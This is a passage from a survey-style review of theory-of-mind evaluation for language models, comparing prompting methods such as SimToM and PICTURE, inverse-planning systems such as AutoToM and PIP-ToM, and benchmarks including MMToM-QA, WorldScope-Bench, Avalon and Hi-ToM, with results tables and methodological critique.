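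*TimeToM* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a timeline, in which the model numbers the events and lists which ones each character knew about. With this method, GPT-4 got 98.75% of ToMi's false-belief questions right, 11 points more than with SimToM. The timeline is mainly for nested questions, which the model answers by finding the times when two characters were both present.

*Decompose-ToM* (Sarangi, Elgarf and Salam, 2025) has the model go through the story one sentence at a time and decide whether the character saw what it describes, using a running record of who is where. For nested questions, the model filters the result again for the next character. This takes many more calls to the model, and a mistake in one round can cause more in the next. If the first round deletes the sentence in which somebody enters a room, the second round may delete everything that person saw there.

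*EnigmaToM* (2025) adds a trained knowledge base that supplies the states of people and objects. Agentic-ToM, by some of the same researchers as Decompose-ToM, gives the model tools for analysing a character's perspective and lets it choose when to use them.

### Removing a fact or resisting it

In August 2026, Jeon and Lee argued that all these methods avoid inhibition instead of achieving it. They compared filtering to cheating on the Stroop test, in which a person sees the word "blue" printed in red ink and must name the colour of the ink. This is difficult because the person has to resist reading out the word. Someone who first rewrote the word as "red" would answer correctly without inhibiting anything. Similarly, a model whose text no longer mentions the move does not have to resist naming the new location.

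The paper defines inhibition only by how a model answers, not by what happens inside it. Its second, practical objection to filtering is that a filter has to return an exact subset of the story or a structured list, and earlier research suggests that strict output formats make models reason worse.

Jeon and Lee first tested whether a model could disregard events a character had missed if the text said that the character didn't know about them. In stories from Percept-ToMi, they put the character's name and "does not know that" before each missed event. The events were still in the text, but the models did substantially better on false-belief questions and no worse on true-belief ones.

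The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a character in a true-belief story misses little, so filtering hardly changes the text. The first result is more informative when compared with Jung and colleagues' experiment, in which giving models a list of who had perceived each event often didn't help. The same information did help when it was presented as a plain statement that the character did not know something. As in the GPT-4 example with the transparent container, however, the researchers had made the crucial judgement about what the character had access to.

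Their method, PICTURE, has the model make that judgement. The first prompt contains the story, the question, and an instruction to work out step by step which events the character does and does not know about. For ToMi it also includes SimToM's three rules. The second prompt contains the model's reasoning and a request for a final answer. It does not repeat the original story, but the reasoning normally mentions the events that the character missed.

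In one ToMi story, Liam enters a front yard where there is a radish in a crate. After he leaves, Owen moves the radish to a bottle. With PICTURE, GPT-3.5 went through all the events, wrote that Liam did not know about the last one, and answered "the crate". With SimToM, the model kept only the sentences in which Liam arrived and left. It then answered from this filtered story, which did not mention the radish, and chose "the bottle".

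### How PICTURE compares with filtering

Jeon and Lee compared the methods on false-belief questions from three benchmarks. The FANToM questions offered a choice between two beliefs, so these scores are not comparable with the joint scores above. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two larger models.

| Model and benchmark | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | PercepToM | SimToM | PICTURE |
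|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, BigToM | 41.1 | 56.1 | 45.7 | 70.4 | 86.0 |
| GPT-3.5, ToMi | 64.6 | 55.3 | 79.7 | 81.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-3.5, FANToM | 10.8 | 49.1 | 25.3 | 27.0 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o, BigToM | 88.6 | 90.2 | 87.5 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4o, ToMi | 80.2 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 90.5 |
| GPT-4o, FANToM | 52.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 91.5 |

PICTURE scored highest every time, and also with two Llama 2 models. Jeon and Lee reported an average lead of 7.3 percentage points on false-belief questions. The wording of the new instruction mattered little. On ToMi, GPT-3.5 scored between 82.3% and 83.5% with six ways of asking what the character did and did not know, but only about 57% when an irrelevant remark such as "It's a beautiful day" replaced the instruction.

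To see why the filter did worse, they read GPT-3.5's output for 50 false-belief questions from ToMi. SimToM kept an event the character had not seen in 18% of cases and deleted one the character had seen in 30%. With PICTURE, the model made the corresponding mistakes in 2% and 6% of cases. The sample is small, but differences of nine cases against one and fifteen against three are unlikely to be due to chance. At least 30% of SimToM's filtered stories therefore contained a mistake, but only 19% of its answers to the full set of false-belief questions were wrong, so some of the mistakes were probably harmless.

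A mistake in filtering can also make a story more misleading than the original. In a BigToM item, an assistant replaces a baker's jar of raisins with a jar of sultanas, and the last sentence says that the baker, Amaury, doesn't notice. GPT-3.5's filter kept the swap and deleted only that last sentence, and the model then answered "sultanas". With PICTURE, the model made the same mistake at first, writing that Amaury was aware of the swap, but it then recalled that the story said he hadn't noticed and corrected itself. Free-form reasoning allows such a correction, but the model can't go back to a sentence that a filter has deleted.

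PICTURE also fails when the model misjudges what a character saw. Jeon and Lee examined 50 of its wrong answers on ToMi and found that 80% of them misdescribed the character's perspective. In one story, Emma is in the lounge when Alexander moves some peas, and she leaves afterwards. The model wrote that she had left before the move.

### Where filtering hurts

On FANToM's false-belief questions, GPT-3.5 scored 27.0% with SimToM and 49.1% with plain chain-of-thought. One conversation suggests why. Richard leaves to receive a delivery, and Elena then tells Kobe about the biggest challenge she has faced as a parent. The model must say what Richard believes that challenge was, choosing between Elena's actual answer and "Richard is unaware". A correct filter deletes Elena's remark, but the first option repeats it. The filtered text doesn't show that Richard missed anything, so the model has to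 infer this from the absence of an answer. In ToMi, by contrast, the object's old location is still in the filtered story.

Other results support this explanation. When GPT-3.5 filtered the conversation and then reasoned step by step, it scored 52.8%, slightly better than with reasoning alone. SimToM also did well on FANToM in Sarangi and colleagues' tests, where GPT-4o scored 90.4% on the short conversations with SimToM and 74% with chain-of-thought. Their own question prompt included a rule that you don't know an answer if the conversation you know doesn't mention it. They drew on their own prompts to adapt SimToM, so SimToM probably benefited from the same rule.

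Jeon and Lee also added filtering to PICTURE. GPT-3.5 wrote out what the character did and did not know, deleted everything except the known events, and answered from what was left. Its false-belief score fell by less than two points on ToMi, about five on BigToM, and 23.5 on FANToM, from 58.1% to 34.6%. Jeon and Lee attribute the decline to new mistakes in the filtering step. But that step also deletes the statement that the character doesn't know something, which the model needs most on FANToM. The experiment cannot separate the two causes, though the larger drop on FANToM suggests that deleting the statement contributed.

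The true-belief controls change the comparison again. On FANToM, GPT-3.5 scored 91.8% on true beliefs with SimToM, against 77.2% with chain-of-thought. If true and false beliefs count equally, chain-of-thought leads by only four points, 63.2% to 59.4%. GPT-4o showed the reverse pattern with PICTURE, with its best score on false beliefs (91.5%) but its worst on true beliefs (79.6%). PercepToM scored 79.4% on false beliefs and 92.7% on true beliefs, for a slightly higher average than PICTURE, 86.1% to 85.6%. Prompting a model to identify what a character does not know may lead it to infer ignorance where there is none. On ToMi, though, GPT-4o also scored much higher on true beliefs with PICTURE (91.1%) than with SimToM (72.2%).

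Different studies also disagree about how well SimToM works. With SimToM, GPT-4o scored 88.1% on ToMi's false-belief questions in Jeon and Lee's tests but only 45% in Jung and colleagues'. *EnigmaToM* reports that, on ToMi as a whole, SimToM did worse than direct answering for six of seven models, including GPT-4o, although several of the gaps were within the margin of error. Differences in prompts, question selection or answer format may explain the disagreement. A single study's ranking of these methods is therefore weak evidence about which one a new test should use.

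### Newer models, rival methods and unstated beliefs

Most of this evidence comes from models that newer ones surpassed long ago. Jeon and Lee repeated their main comparison with three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and PICTURE again did best on all three benchmarks. SimToM no longer did worse than chain-of-thought on FANToM's false beliefs, and Gemma 3 scored 60.6% with SimToM and 29.5% with chain-of-thought. But these three models are small, and none of the studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which already reason at length before they answer and may state what a character doesn't know without a special prompt.

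More elaborate filters also sometimes beat PICTURE. With GPT-3.5, Agentic-ToM scored 64.5% on FANToM's false-belief questions, against 58.1% for PICTURE. On all the FANToM questions, Agentic-ToM scored 75.4%, EnigmaToM 68.0% and PICTURE 65.0%. PICTURE did better than both on ToMi and BigToM, and it needs only two calls to the model and no extra tools.

PICTURE's advantage is greatest on questions where the main difficulty is ignoring what the character missed. On OpenToM's simplest location questions, GPT-3.5's F1 score was 85.4 with PICTURE and 63.3 with the next best method. On the questions about characters' attitudes, the scores were 52.1 and 49.3. Jeon and Lee note that the attitude questions often assume that the character saw everything relevant, so there is less information to ignore.

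Inhibition also doesn't give the model any beliefs beyond those already in the text. In one version of the letter story, Liam knows that Owen locks loose letters in the safe every evening. A model may correctly write that Liam did not see Owen move the letter and still answer "the drawer", because it has not considered what Liam would expect.

Wilf and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in SimToM. They tried it on 30 questions from CosmosQA, a reading test based on everyday writing with no all-knowing narrator. One question asked why a blogger's love interest had not returned a message. When asked for that person's perspective, GPT-3.5 suggested that schoolwork might have taken priority. The post mentioned studying only in passing, but the guess led to the right answer. In other cases the model invented details, and once it based a whole perspective on a premise that wasn't in the question.

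## Inferring a belief or a hidden fact that the text does not state

Suppose Liam comes back to the office, walks past the drawer where he left the letter and opens the safe. He perceives all of this, so a correct filter keeps it, but his filtered story doesn't state where he thinks the letter is. The reader has to infer that from his behaviour. Several benchmarks consist largely of questions like this. In others, the language model itself is given only part of the information and must infer what follows from it.

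### What a search reveals about the searcher

MMToM-QA, which Chuanyang Jin and colleagues released in 2024, is about people looking for things at home. It has 134 videos with accompanying text, made in the household simulator VirtualHome, and 600 questions with two possible answers each. Half the questions are about what the person believes and half are about what the person wants. According to Liao and colleagues, who tested their own method on the benchmark, the questions cover true beliefs, false beliefs and beliefs that change during the search.

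In an item of this kind, Marta might be in a kitchen with cheese on the counter and wine in the fridge. She walks past the counter and opens a cabinet. A goal question would be whether she is more likely to be looking for the cheese or the wine. The answer is the wine, because she could easily have taken the cheese. In a belief question, the goal is given. If Marta wants the wine, does she think it might be in the cabinet? She probably does, because she has just opened the cabinet.

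Passing over an object is evidence about Marta's goal only if she can see the object. When she walks past the closed fridge, she may still want something inside it. But if the reader knows that she wants the wine, walking past the fridge suggests that she doesn't think the wine is in there. Both inferences depend on people going fairly directly to what they want. They fail if Marta is tidying up, or saving the cheese for later.

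Filtering deletes the statement that the wine is in the fridge, which Marta doesn't know, but it can't add a statement of what she wants. This fits GPT-4o's scores, which rose from 55.7% to 75.7% on the belief questions with SimToM, the two-prompt filtering method, but fell from 32.3% to 26.3% on the goal questions. Guessing on the goal questions would have given about 50%.

### When several people act and talk

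MuMA-ToM, which Haojun Shi and colleagues published in 2025, adds conversation and a second person. It uses the same simulator and has 225 episodes and 900 multiple-choice questions. The questions are split equally among beliefs about objects, *social goals* (such as helping or hindering somebody), and what one person believes another wants.

In the scene where Jessica sends Kevin to look for a magazine in an empty cabinet, the reader might have to say where Jessica thought the magazine was, whether she was trying to help Kevin, and what she thought he wanted. The answers depend on one another, because the same advice could be meant to help or to mislead, depending on where Jessica thought the magazine was.

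The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Liao and colleagues report for people and for two models answering directly.

| Question type | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA, belief | 97.5 | 55.7 | 98.0 |
| MMToM-QA, goal | 88.5 | 32.3 | 49.7 |
| MuMA-ToM, belief | 98.9 | 85.3 | 89.7 |
| MuMA-ToM, social goal | 94.4 | 57.0 | 84.7 |
| MuMA-ToM, belief about another's goal | 87.1 | 48.3 | 82.0 |

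GPT-5.4 matched people on MMToM-QA's belief questions but did no better than chance on its goal questions. An average near 50% can hide a systematic error. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 44.7% on the goal questions overall but only 1.3% on those where the person's belief had changed during the search. Guessing between the two options would have scored about 50%, so the model consistently chose the wrong answer on these questions. It may have named objects that the person had found and left behind, as GPT-4o did when it concluded that Karen wanted the chips she had left in the microwave.

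People also answer goal questions less accurately than belief questions, which suggests that some goal questions are ambiguous. A model that scores above 88.5% matches the answer key more often than people do, but it isn't necessarily better at reasoning about the searcher.

### Working backwards from actions

Inverse planning methods start from a description of how people choose actions based on what they want and believe. They then work backwards from an observed action to the goals and beliefs that would explain it. Older systems needed a programmer to specify every possible state and action. Newer methods use a language model for part of this work.

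- **BIP-ALM**, which Jin and colleagues published with MMToM-QA, uses a fixed model of an agent who acts on incomplete information. A language model estimates how likely each action would be under a given goal and belief.
- **LIMP**, from the researchers behind MuMA-ToM, does inverse planning in ordinary language and extends it to social goals.
- **AutoToM**, which Zhining Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, also builds the agent model. It selects the variables a question needs, such as a goal, a belief or an observation, and decides which of them influence which.
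- **ThoughtTracing**, also from 2025, writes several hypotheses about a person's thoughts in ordinary language and revises them as the person perceives things and acts.

Marta's search can show how one such revision works. Suppose the method has three hypotheses about her and gives each a *weight*, a number for how plausible it is. The weights add up to 1. Marta then walks past the cheese and opens the cabinet. For each hypothesis, a language model estimates how likely she would be to do that if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule gives the new weight:

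new weight = (old weight × chance of the action under this hypothesis) / (sum of these products over all the hypotheses).

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Hypothesis | Old weight | Chance of the action | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the cheese | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| She wants the wine and thinks it is in the cabinet | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
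| She wants the wine and thinks it is in the fridge | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.32, so the weight of the second hypothesis becomes 0.27 / 0.32, or about 0.84. The combined weight of the two wine hypotheses rises from 0.60 to 0.94. One action therefore changes the estimates of both her goal and her belief.

Now suppose Marta finds the cabinet empty. If she thought the wine was there, she no longer does, so the method has to rewrite that hypothesis to say that she wants the wine and has just learned it isn't in the cabinet. The hypothesis's weight need not change, because Marta's surprise doesn't make it less likely that she had expected to find the wine there. Each hypothesis describes what Marta thinks about the kitchen, and its weight is how likely the observer considers that description to be true. A method that confuses Marta's beliefs with the observer's would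 conclude from the empty cabinet that she had never expected the wine to be there.

The calculation depends on the language model's estimates. If the model rates it as fairly likely that someone who wants cheese would walk past it, the wrong hypothesis will keep its weight. This may be why ThoughtTracing, using GPT-4o and text descriptions only, scored 78.4% on MMToM-QA's belief questions but only 37.8% on its goal questions. The calculation also can't give weight to a hypothesis that isn't on the list, such as that Marta is looking for a glass. Multiple-choice questions don't expose this weakness because they supply the hypotheses.

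The next table compares the other methods, all with GPT-4o as the underlying model.

| Method | MMToM-QA, belief | MMToM-QA, goal | MuMA-ToM, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIP-ALM | 64.3 | 48.0 | 35.3 |
| LIMP | 60.0 | 50.7 | 76.6 |
| AutoToM | 96.7 | 69.3 | 81.4 |
| PIP-ToM | 99.7 | 90.3 | 92.6 |

PDDL-Mind, which translates stories into a planning language, averages about 88% on each benchmark. Liao and colleagues, who built PIP-ToM, reported these figures. They gave AutoToM and PIP-ToM identical records of the events in each video, so better video processing can't explain the difference between the two methods' results.

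In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026) object that methods such as BIP-ALM and AutoToM treat beliefs as separate and unchanging. In a wildfire, somebody may believe that their home is in danger and that they might be injured, and each belief can strengthen the other. Their model represents several beliefs and the links between them, which change over time. It learns these links from records of what people did in real evacuations, without belief labels. They report that the model predicts people's actions better and that the beliefs it infers are consistent with human reasoning. The objection applies less to ThoughtTracing, which revises beliefs over time. It also matters less for a short search for one bottle of wine than for an hours-long evacuation.

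### Evidence that is available and evidence that is relevant

PIP-ToM, from October 2026, combines access with inference. It lets an event count as evidence for a claim about somebody's mind only if the event meets three conditions:

- The person had access to it, by perceiving it, hearing about it or doing it.
- It comes from a suitable source.
- It bears on the claim in question.

Kevin heard Jessica say that the magazine was in the cabinet. PIP-ToM records that she said this but doesn't treat it as proof of where the magazine was. Her remark is also weak evidence of whether she meant to help unless it is combined with what she believed.

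PIP-ToM then adjusts the scores of an inverse planning model. Evidence that supports a claim multiplies its score by a factor above 1, and evidence that contradicts it by a factor below 1. Missing or irrelevant evidence has a factor of 1 and changes nothing. The rule is

adjusted score = min(1, original score × factor).

Suppose Marta has found the cabinet empty, and the inverse planning model gives a score of 0.6 to "she thinks the wine is in the cabinet" and 0.5 to "she thinks it is in the fridge". The failed search contradicts the first claim, and an illustrative factor of 0.4 lowers its score to 0.24. She hasn't opened the fridge, so the second claim's score stays at 0.5. If nothing else distinguishes the claims, the fridge's share of the total rises from 0.5 / 1.1, or 45%, to 0.5 / 0.74, or 68%. Liao and colleagues describe these adjustments as heuristic, so the shares rank the answers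 but aren't reliable probabilities.

To measure how much each part contributes, they removed the limits on access in one test and the adjustment for relevance in another. The table gives the results with GPT-4o.

| Question type | Full method | Without limits on access | Without relevance adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA, belief | 99.7 | 97.7 | 96.7 |
| MMToM-QA, goal | 90.3 | 76.0 | 70.5 |
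| MuMA-ToM, belief | 96.7 | 96.0 | 86.8 |
| MuMA-ToM, social goal | 84.3 | 84.7 | 67.7 |
| MuMA-ToM, belief about another's goal | 96.7 | 87.7 | 86.3 |

Questions about a searcher's goal require a model to limit the evidence to what the person had access to and to judge its relevance. For social goals, the first step made no difference, while the second raised the score by almost 17 points. Improving only the first step would therefore be unlikely to help a model tell whether Jessica meant to mislead Kevin.

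Liao and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to measuring which items are answerable after filtering. The program matched the evidence directly against the answer options, without inverse planning, wherever it could. This worked for 96.7% of MMToM-QA's belief questions and 66.3% of MuMA-ToM's, and every resulting answer was correct. It worked for only 11.3% of the social-goal questions. The belief half of MMToM-QA therefore tests inference much less than its household searches suggest, which helps explain why GPT-5.4 could score 98% on beliefs and still fail on goals.

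PIP-ToM's largest improvement also has more to do with tracking what a character can observe than with inferring beliefs. In 50 scenarios based on Hi-ToM, a set of text stories, a character sees an object in one place before somebody moves it to one of two others. The character may or may not see the move, so each scenario has four versions, and a method solves the scenario only if it gets the character's belief right in all four. GPT-4o alone solved 6%, AutoToM 18% and PIP-ToM 96%. When Liao and colleagues removed the limits on what the character could observe, PIP-ToM's accuracy on the unseen moves fell from 99% to 22%, and all 78 wrong answers gave the object's real location. A story correctly filtered to what the character observed is enough to answer all of these belief questions. PIP-ToM also received records that already contained cues about who could see or hear each event, so it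 did not have to work that out from ordinary prose.

Facts that a character doesn't know can also distort an inference without appearing in the answer. Liao and colleagues examined 121 questions that the full method answered correctly and the version without access limits got wrong. In 22 of them, the wrong answer was the real state of affairs. In another 37, the model explained what somebody did using events the character didn't know about, for example by interpreting an earlier action in light of a later outcome. Counting only answers that name the real location would miss these 37 errors.

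### Whether inferences agree with predictions

A person who understands how beliefs lead to actions should be able to predict actions from beliefs and infer beliefs from actions. If Marta wants wine and thinks it is in the cabinet, she will go to the cabinet. If she wants wine and goes to the cabinet, she probably thinks it is there. A model that had learned these two inferences as separate patterns could get one right and the other wrong.

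*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether GPT-4o's answers in the two directions agree. Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each container holds, and he likes at least one of the two fruits. He opens one container and takes something from it. Nine combinations of beliefs, three possible preferences and nine combinations of actual contents make 243 situations.

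Crossing the room makes sense only if Jason thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he does. This is true in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and preferences, so the box is the right prediction in the other 23, or about 85%. Crossing to the basket is also much stronger evidence of what Jason believes than opening the box. If he likes only apples and crosses to the basket, he must think the box holds only oranges and the basket holds either apples or both fruits, which leaves two of the nine possible combinations of beliefs. If he opens the box, the other seven all fit.

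GPT-4o's predictions of Jason's actions matched a rule-based model of human reasoning more closely than they matched simpler models that left out his beliefs, his desires or the distance. Muchovej and colleagues then moved the same logical problem to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each may be an action film, a romance or both, and the character can't tell which in advance. A model that reasoned about beliefs and desires in general should have given matching answers in the two settings. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of answers would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

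| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| The beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 |
| The desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 |

Beliefs transferred fairly well, while desires hardly did. Some of the difference between the settings may be reasonable, because waiting 85 minutes for a film isn't obviously as unappealing as walking 50 steps for an apple.

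The consistency test avoids this problem by comparing GPT-4o's answers within a single setting. In the strict version, the researchers applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's own predictions to calculate which beliefs and desires it should infer from an action, then compared these with the ones it did infer. In the lenient version, they added the inferred belief or desire to the prediction question and checked whether GPT-4o predicted the action it had been explaining. For example, suppose GPT-4o says Jason went to the basket because he thinks the box holds only oranges. If it then predicts that someone who believes this and likes only apples would open the box, its explanation is inconsistent with its predictions. GPT-4o could pass this test without reasoning as people do, but it fell short of the expected near-perfect agreement on both versions, in both settings.

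The inconsistency means that a good score for predicting actions is weak evidence that a model can infer beliefs from actions, so a benchmark should test both abilities. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated, but falling short of near-perfect agreement doesn't establish that. People contradict themselves too, and the paper doesn't report how consistent they are on the same questions.

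The researchers tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. They expect other language models to behave similarly, but models that reason at length before answering may do better. Repeating the lenient test on a current model would take little work, since it needs no human answers or answer key.

### When the model itself sees only part of the scene

In all these tests the reader knows more than the character. A test can also give the model a partial view and ask what follows from it. The model then doesn't have to ignore facts that somebody else doesn't know, but it still has to reason from incomplete evidence.

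WorldScope-Bench, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, does this with computer-generated pictures of tables on which some objects hide others. The correct answer depends on all the complete scenes that are compatible with the pictures. A claim is

- **true** if it holds in every compatible scene,
- **false** if it holds in none of them,
- **non-identifiable** if it holds in some and not in others.

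The correct answer depends on the size of the hidden area. Suppose a plant hides a narrow strip of the table, and no pen or laptop is visible. "There is no pen" is non-identifiable, because a pen could lie behind the plant. But if the strip is too narrow for a laptop, "there is no laptop" is true. The program that produces the answer key checks whether an object of the right size could fit into the hidden area without overlapping other objects or hanging over the table's edge.

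The benchmark's 5,000 questions cover ten tasks. Some ask for the status of a claim or the strongest conclusion that the pictures support. Others ask which further picture would settle a claim, or which of the pictures are unnecessary. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions about the status of a claim and on all ten tasks together. The questions about status have three possible answers, so guessing would get about 33% of them right.

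| Model | Status of a claim | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42.8 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.2 | 33.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.8 | 24.3 |
| WorldFlow | 62.0 | 64.3 |

Wang and colleagues built their own system, WorldFlow, on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and trained it on 1.2 million similar questions, so the comparison with models that lacked this training is uneven. Much of WorldFlow's advantage depends on familiar room structures. It scored 85.2% on scenes with structures it had seen in training and 50.4% on scenes with new ones. The general models may have scored low for several reasons. Some tasks require a complete set of correct choices, and a model may reason well about hidden space but misjudge which objects are visible. Wang and colleagues reviewed every question by hand but give no human score, so it isn't clear how well a careful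 person would do.

### Hidden roles in Avalon

In the board game Avalon, some players, typically two in a six-player game, secretly belong to an evil team, and the others have to find out who they are. The players choose a team for each quest, and each member secretly plays a success or failure card. Good players must play success, while evil players may play either. Chen and colleagues suggest in their survey that tabletop games could help build new theory-of-mind tests, and several studies have used Avalon for this purpose.

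Suppose A and B go on the first quest and one failure card turns up. Before the quest, any of the 15 possible pairs of players could have been the evil pair. The card means that at least one of A and B is evil, which rules out the six pairs that include neither. If the remaining nine pairs are equally likely, A is evil in five of them (about 56%) and C in two (about 22%). Somebody who has only this public information can't tell whether A, B or both are evil. But a good player who went on the quest knows that the other is evil.

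Votes and conversation provide further evidence. One good player, Merlin, knows who the evil players are and tries to steer the others without making this obvious. If the good team completes enough quests, an evil player called the Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin. The Assassin looks for a player whose choices are suspiciously well informed, inferring from behaviour who has access to hidden information, as a reader does when Liam goes straight to the safe.

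*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) separates this inference from the rest of the game. The model reads part of a game's public record and names each player's hidden team. Reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model further by rewarding good answers, improved this ability in Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek models. Training models on the results of whole games was unstable. Winning also depends on persuading others and hiding one's own role, so a model can get better at identifying players' teams without winning more often.

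Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues found in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* that the largest reasoning models play Avalon well but need a great deal of computation. Performance dropped sharply in smaller models that were distilled from the large ones and fast enough for live play. They therefore left the inference about beliefs to a separate probabilistic model and used the language model to handle the language. In *CSP4SDG* (2025), a language model likewise extracts evidence, assertions and hypotheses from the transcript of a quest in a fixed format, and a separate program uses them as constraints to work out the roles. Like inverse planning with a language model, both designs replace some of the model's own judgement with explicit calculation.

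### "Must be so", "probably so" and "cannot be known"

The Avalon example has three kinds of correct answer. Someone who has only the public information can be certain that A or B is evil and can infer that C is probably good, but cannot yet know which of A and B failed the quest. The story about the letter can produce the same three kinds of answer. If Liam finds the drawer empty, he must conclude that the letter is no longer there. If Owen usually locks up loose letters, it is probably in the safe. If several people with different habits were in the office, Liam cannot know where it is.

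In stories, a character's ignorance is different from the reader's uncertainty about what the character knows. A reader with the full conversation can be certain that Kailey doesn't know the dog's breed. When the reader can't tell whether Liam saw Owen move the letter, the uncertainty is only the reader's, because Liam knows what he saw. FANToM has questions whose correct answer is that a character doesn't know something, but none whose correct answer is that the reader can't tell what the character knows.

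| Test | Answer it rewards |
|---|---|
| Muddy-children puzzles | What must be so, given what an agent has seen and heard |
| MMToM-QA, MuMA-ToM and BigToM's backward-belief questions | The more likely explanation, or sometimes the least likely |
| Naming hidden teams in Avalon | The player's real team, even if the record doesn't settle it |
| WorldScope-Bench | What must be so, or "cannot be determined" when the evidence leaves it open |

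Of these, only WorldScope-Bench gives credit for judging that the reader's evidence can't settle a question. Forced choices can penalise sound reasoning. After the failed quest, a model reading the public record can do no better than label A and B evil and the other four good. If the nine pairs are equally likely, this gets about 70% of the players right on average. A model that scored much higher at that point would have been lucky or had other information, so an Avalon score means little without an estimate of how much can be inferred from the record.

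If the answer to a test item is "cannot be known", the item needs proof that the question is open. Wang and colleagues supply this proof in their training data by building, for each of 4,800 cases, three complete scenes that look identical from one camera but differ in what is hidden, for example with no bottles, one bottle or two. If any two of these scenes give different answers, the picture doesn't settle the question. The question may still be open if all three agree, because a fourth scene could give a different answer. The writer of a story about Liam can show that a question is open by writing two full versions, one in which he glanced back through the glass door and one in which he didn't, and checking that everything the reader is told fits both.

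These items also need controls, since a model that always answers "cannot be determined" would get them right without reading the story. Each item can have a second version with one extra clue that settles the answer, such as Liam asking Owen why he moved the letter. A model should get credit only if it withholds judgement on the original and answers the second version correctly.

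## Beliefs about what other characters believe

Suppose Liam stops outside the office and watches through the glass door as Owen moves the letter from the drawer to the safe. Owen doesn't notice him, so Owen thinks Liam still believes the letter is in the drawer. But both men saw the move, so a correct filter for either of them keeps it, and the letter's last location in each filtered story is the safe.

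Filtering twice correctly finds where Owen thinks Liam thinks the letter is. Owen's filtered story includes the move but not Liam's secret watching. In that story Liam has already left when the letter moves, so filtering it again for Liam keeps the letter in the drawer. The order of the two steps matters. To find where Liam thinks Owen thinks the letter is, the reader must filter for Liam first. Liam's story includes Owen moving the letter himself, so filtering it again for Owen puts the letter in the safe.

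TimeToM, the timeline method, is simpler and keeps only the events that both characters perceived. In Hou and colleagues' example, John sees celery moved from a basket to a box and then to a table, but Bob leaves while it is in the box. The last move they both saw was to the box, so John thinks Bob will look there. This works when people can see each other, but it fails for Liam and Owen, who both saw the letter go into the safe. The method also can't be used to distinguish what A thinks B thinks from what B thinks A thinks, because their shared events are the same in both cases. Characters in ToMi seldom spy on one another, and GPT-4 with TimeToM answered 94.5% of its second-order questions correctly. With SimToM, GPT-4 answered 93.75% of first-order questions correctly but only 75.75% of second-order ones.

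Even filtering twice fails if one character later learns what another saw. Suppose a colleague tells Owen that evening that Liam was at the door. Owen now thinks that Liam thinks the letter is in the safe. But Liam didn't hear the colleague's remark, so the second filter deletes it. To get the answer right, the reader has to go back and add the move to the events Owen believes Liam knows about.

### Hi-ToM and a comparison with adults

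*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the Sally-Anne format to fourth-order questions. Five characters enter a room, may move an object, and leave one at a time. In half the stories, some of them then make false claims about where it is. The prompt includes a note that characters tend to lie, and that listeners trust a speaker who left the room after they did. In one story, a pear starts in a red chest. Emma moves it to a blue suitcase and leaves first. Aiden later moves it to a crate and leaves, and Isabella puts it back in the chest and leaves last. Aiden then claims publicly that it is in a blue drawer. Emma believes him because he left after her, but Isabella still believes the pear is in the chest because she put it there and left after him.

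In 2023 GPT-4 answered about 59% of the questions correctly. When He and colleagues gave credit only if the model had also answered every lower-order question about the same story correctly, scores on fourth-order questions fell almost to zero. GPT-4 often seemed to answer an easier question than the one asked. About 60% of its fourth-order answers repeated its first-order answer, though the two questions have the same correct answer in only 22% of cases.

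Newer models do much better. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 400 of the questions. GPT-5.4 scored 77.75% with chain-of-thought, 89.75% with SimToM, and 100% with their own method, RecToM, which builds each character's view from the previous character's view and records where everything is after each event. Their version of SimToM also beat chain-of-thought slightly with Qwen3.5 and clearly with Gemma 4, but did slightly worse with Gemini 3 Flash.

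*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) compares models with adults on 70 true-or-false statements about the mental states of characters in seven short stories. It counts the respondent's own mental state as the first order, so its second order is what other researchers call the first. GPT-4 scored 89% overall and adults scored 90%. On sixth-order statements, by this count, GPT-4 scored 93% and adults scored 82%.

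More than 29,000 people each judged one statement, and Street and colleagues counted the human answer to a statement as correct if most people got it right. The human score would be 100% even if only 60% of people were right about each statement, so it isn't the score of a typical adult. The sixth-order lead was also not statistically significant, since it rests on 14 statements that each model answered under four conditions. In the 2026 journal version, they add that success on these statements may not carry over to natural conversation.

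Psychologists had already found a more basic problem with statements of this kind, which is that a person could follow only part of the chain of mental states and still answer correctly. In *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?*, Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) examined an older test for adults that has much the same format. One of its statements has nine nested mental states and begins "Frank realised that Betty wanted Brian to think". The researchers shortened this statement in 16 ways, from either end, and 14 of the shortened versions had the same answer as the original.

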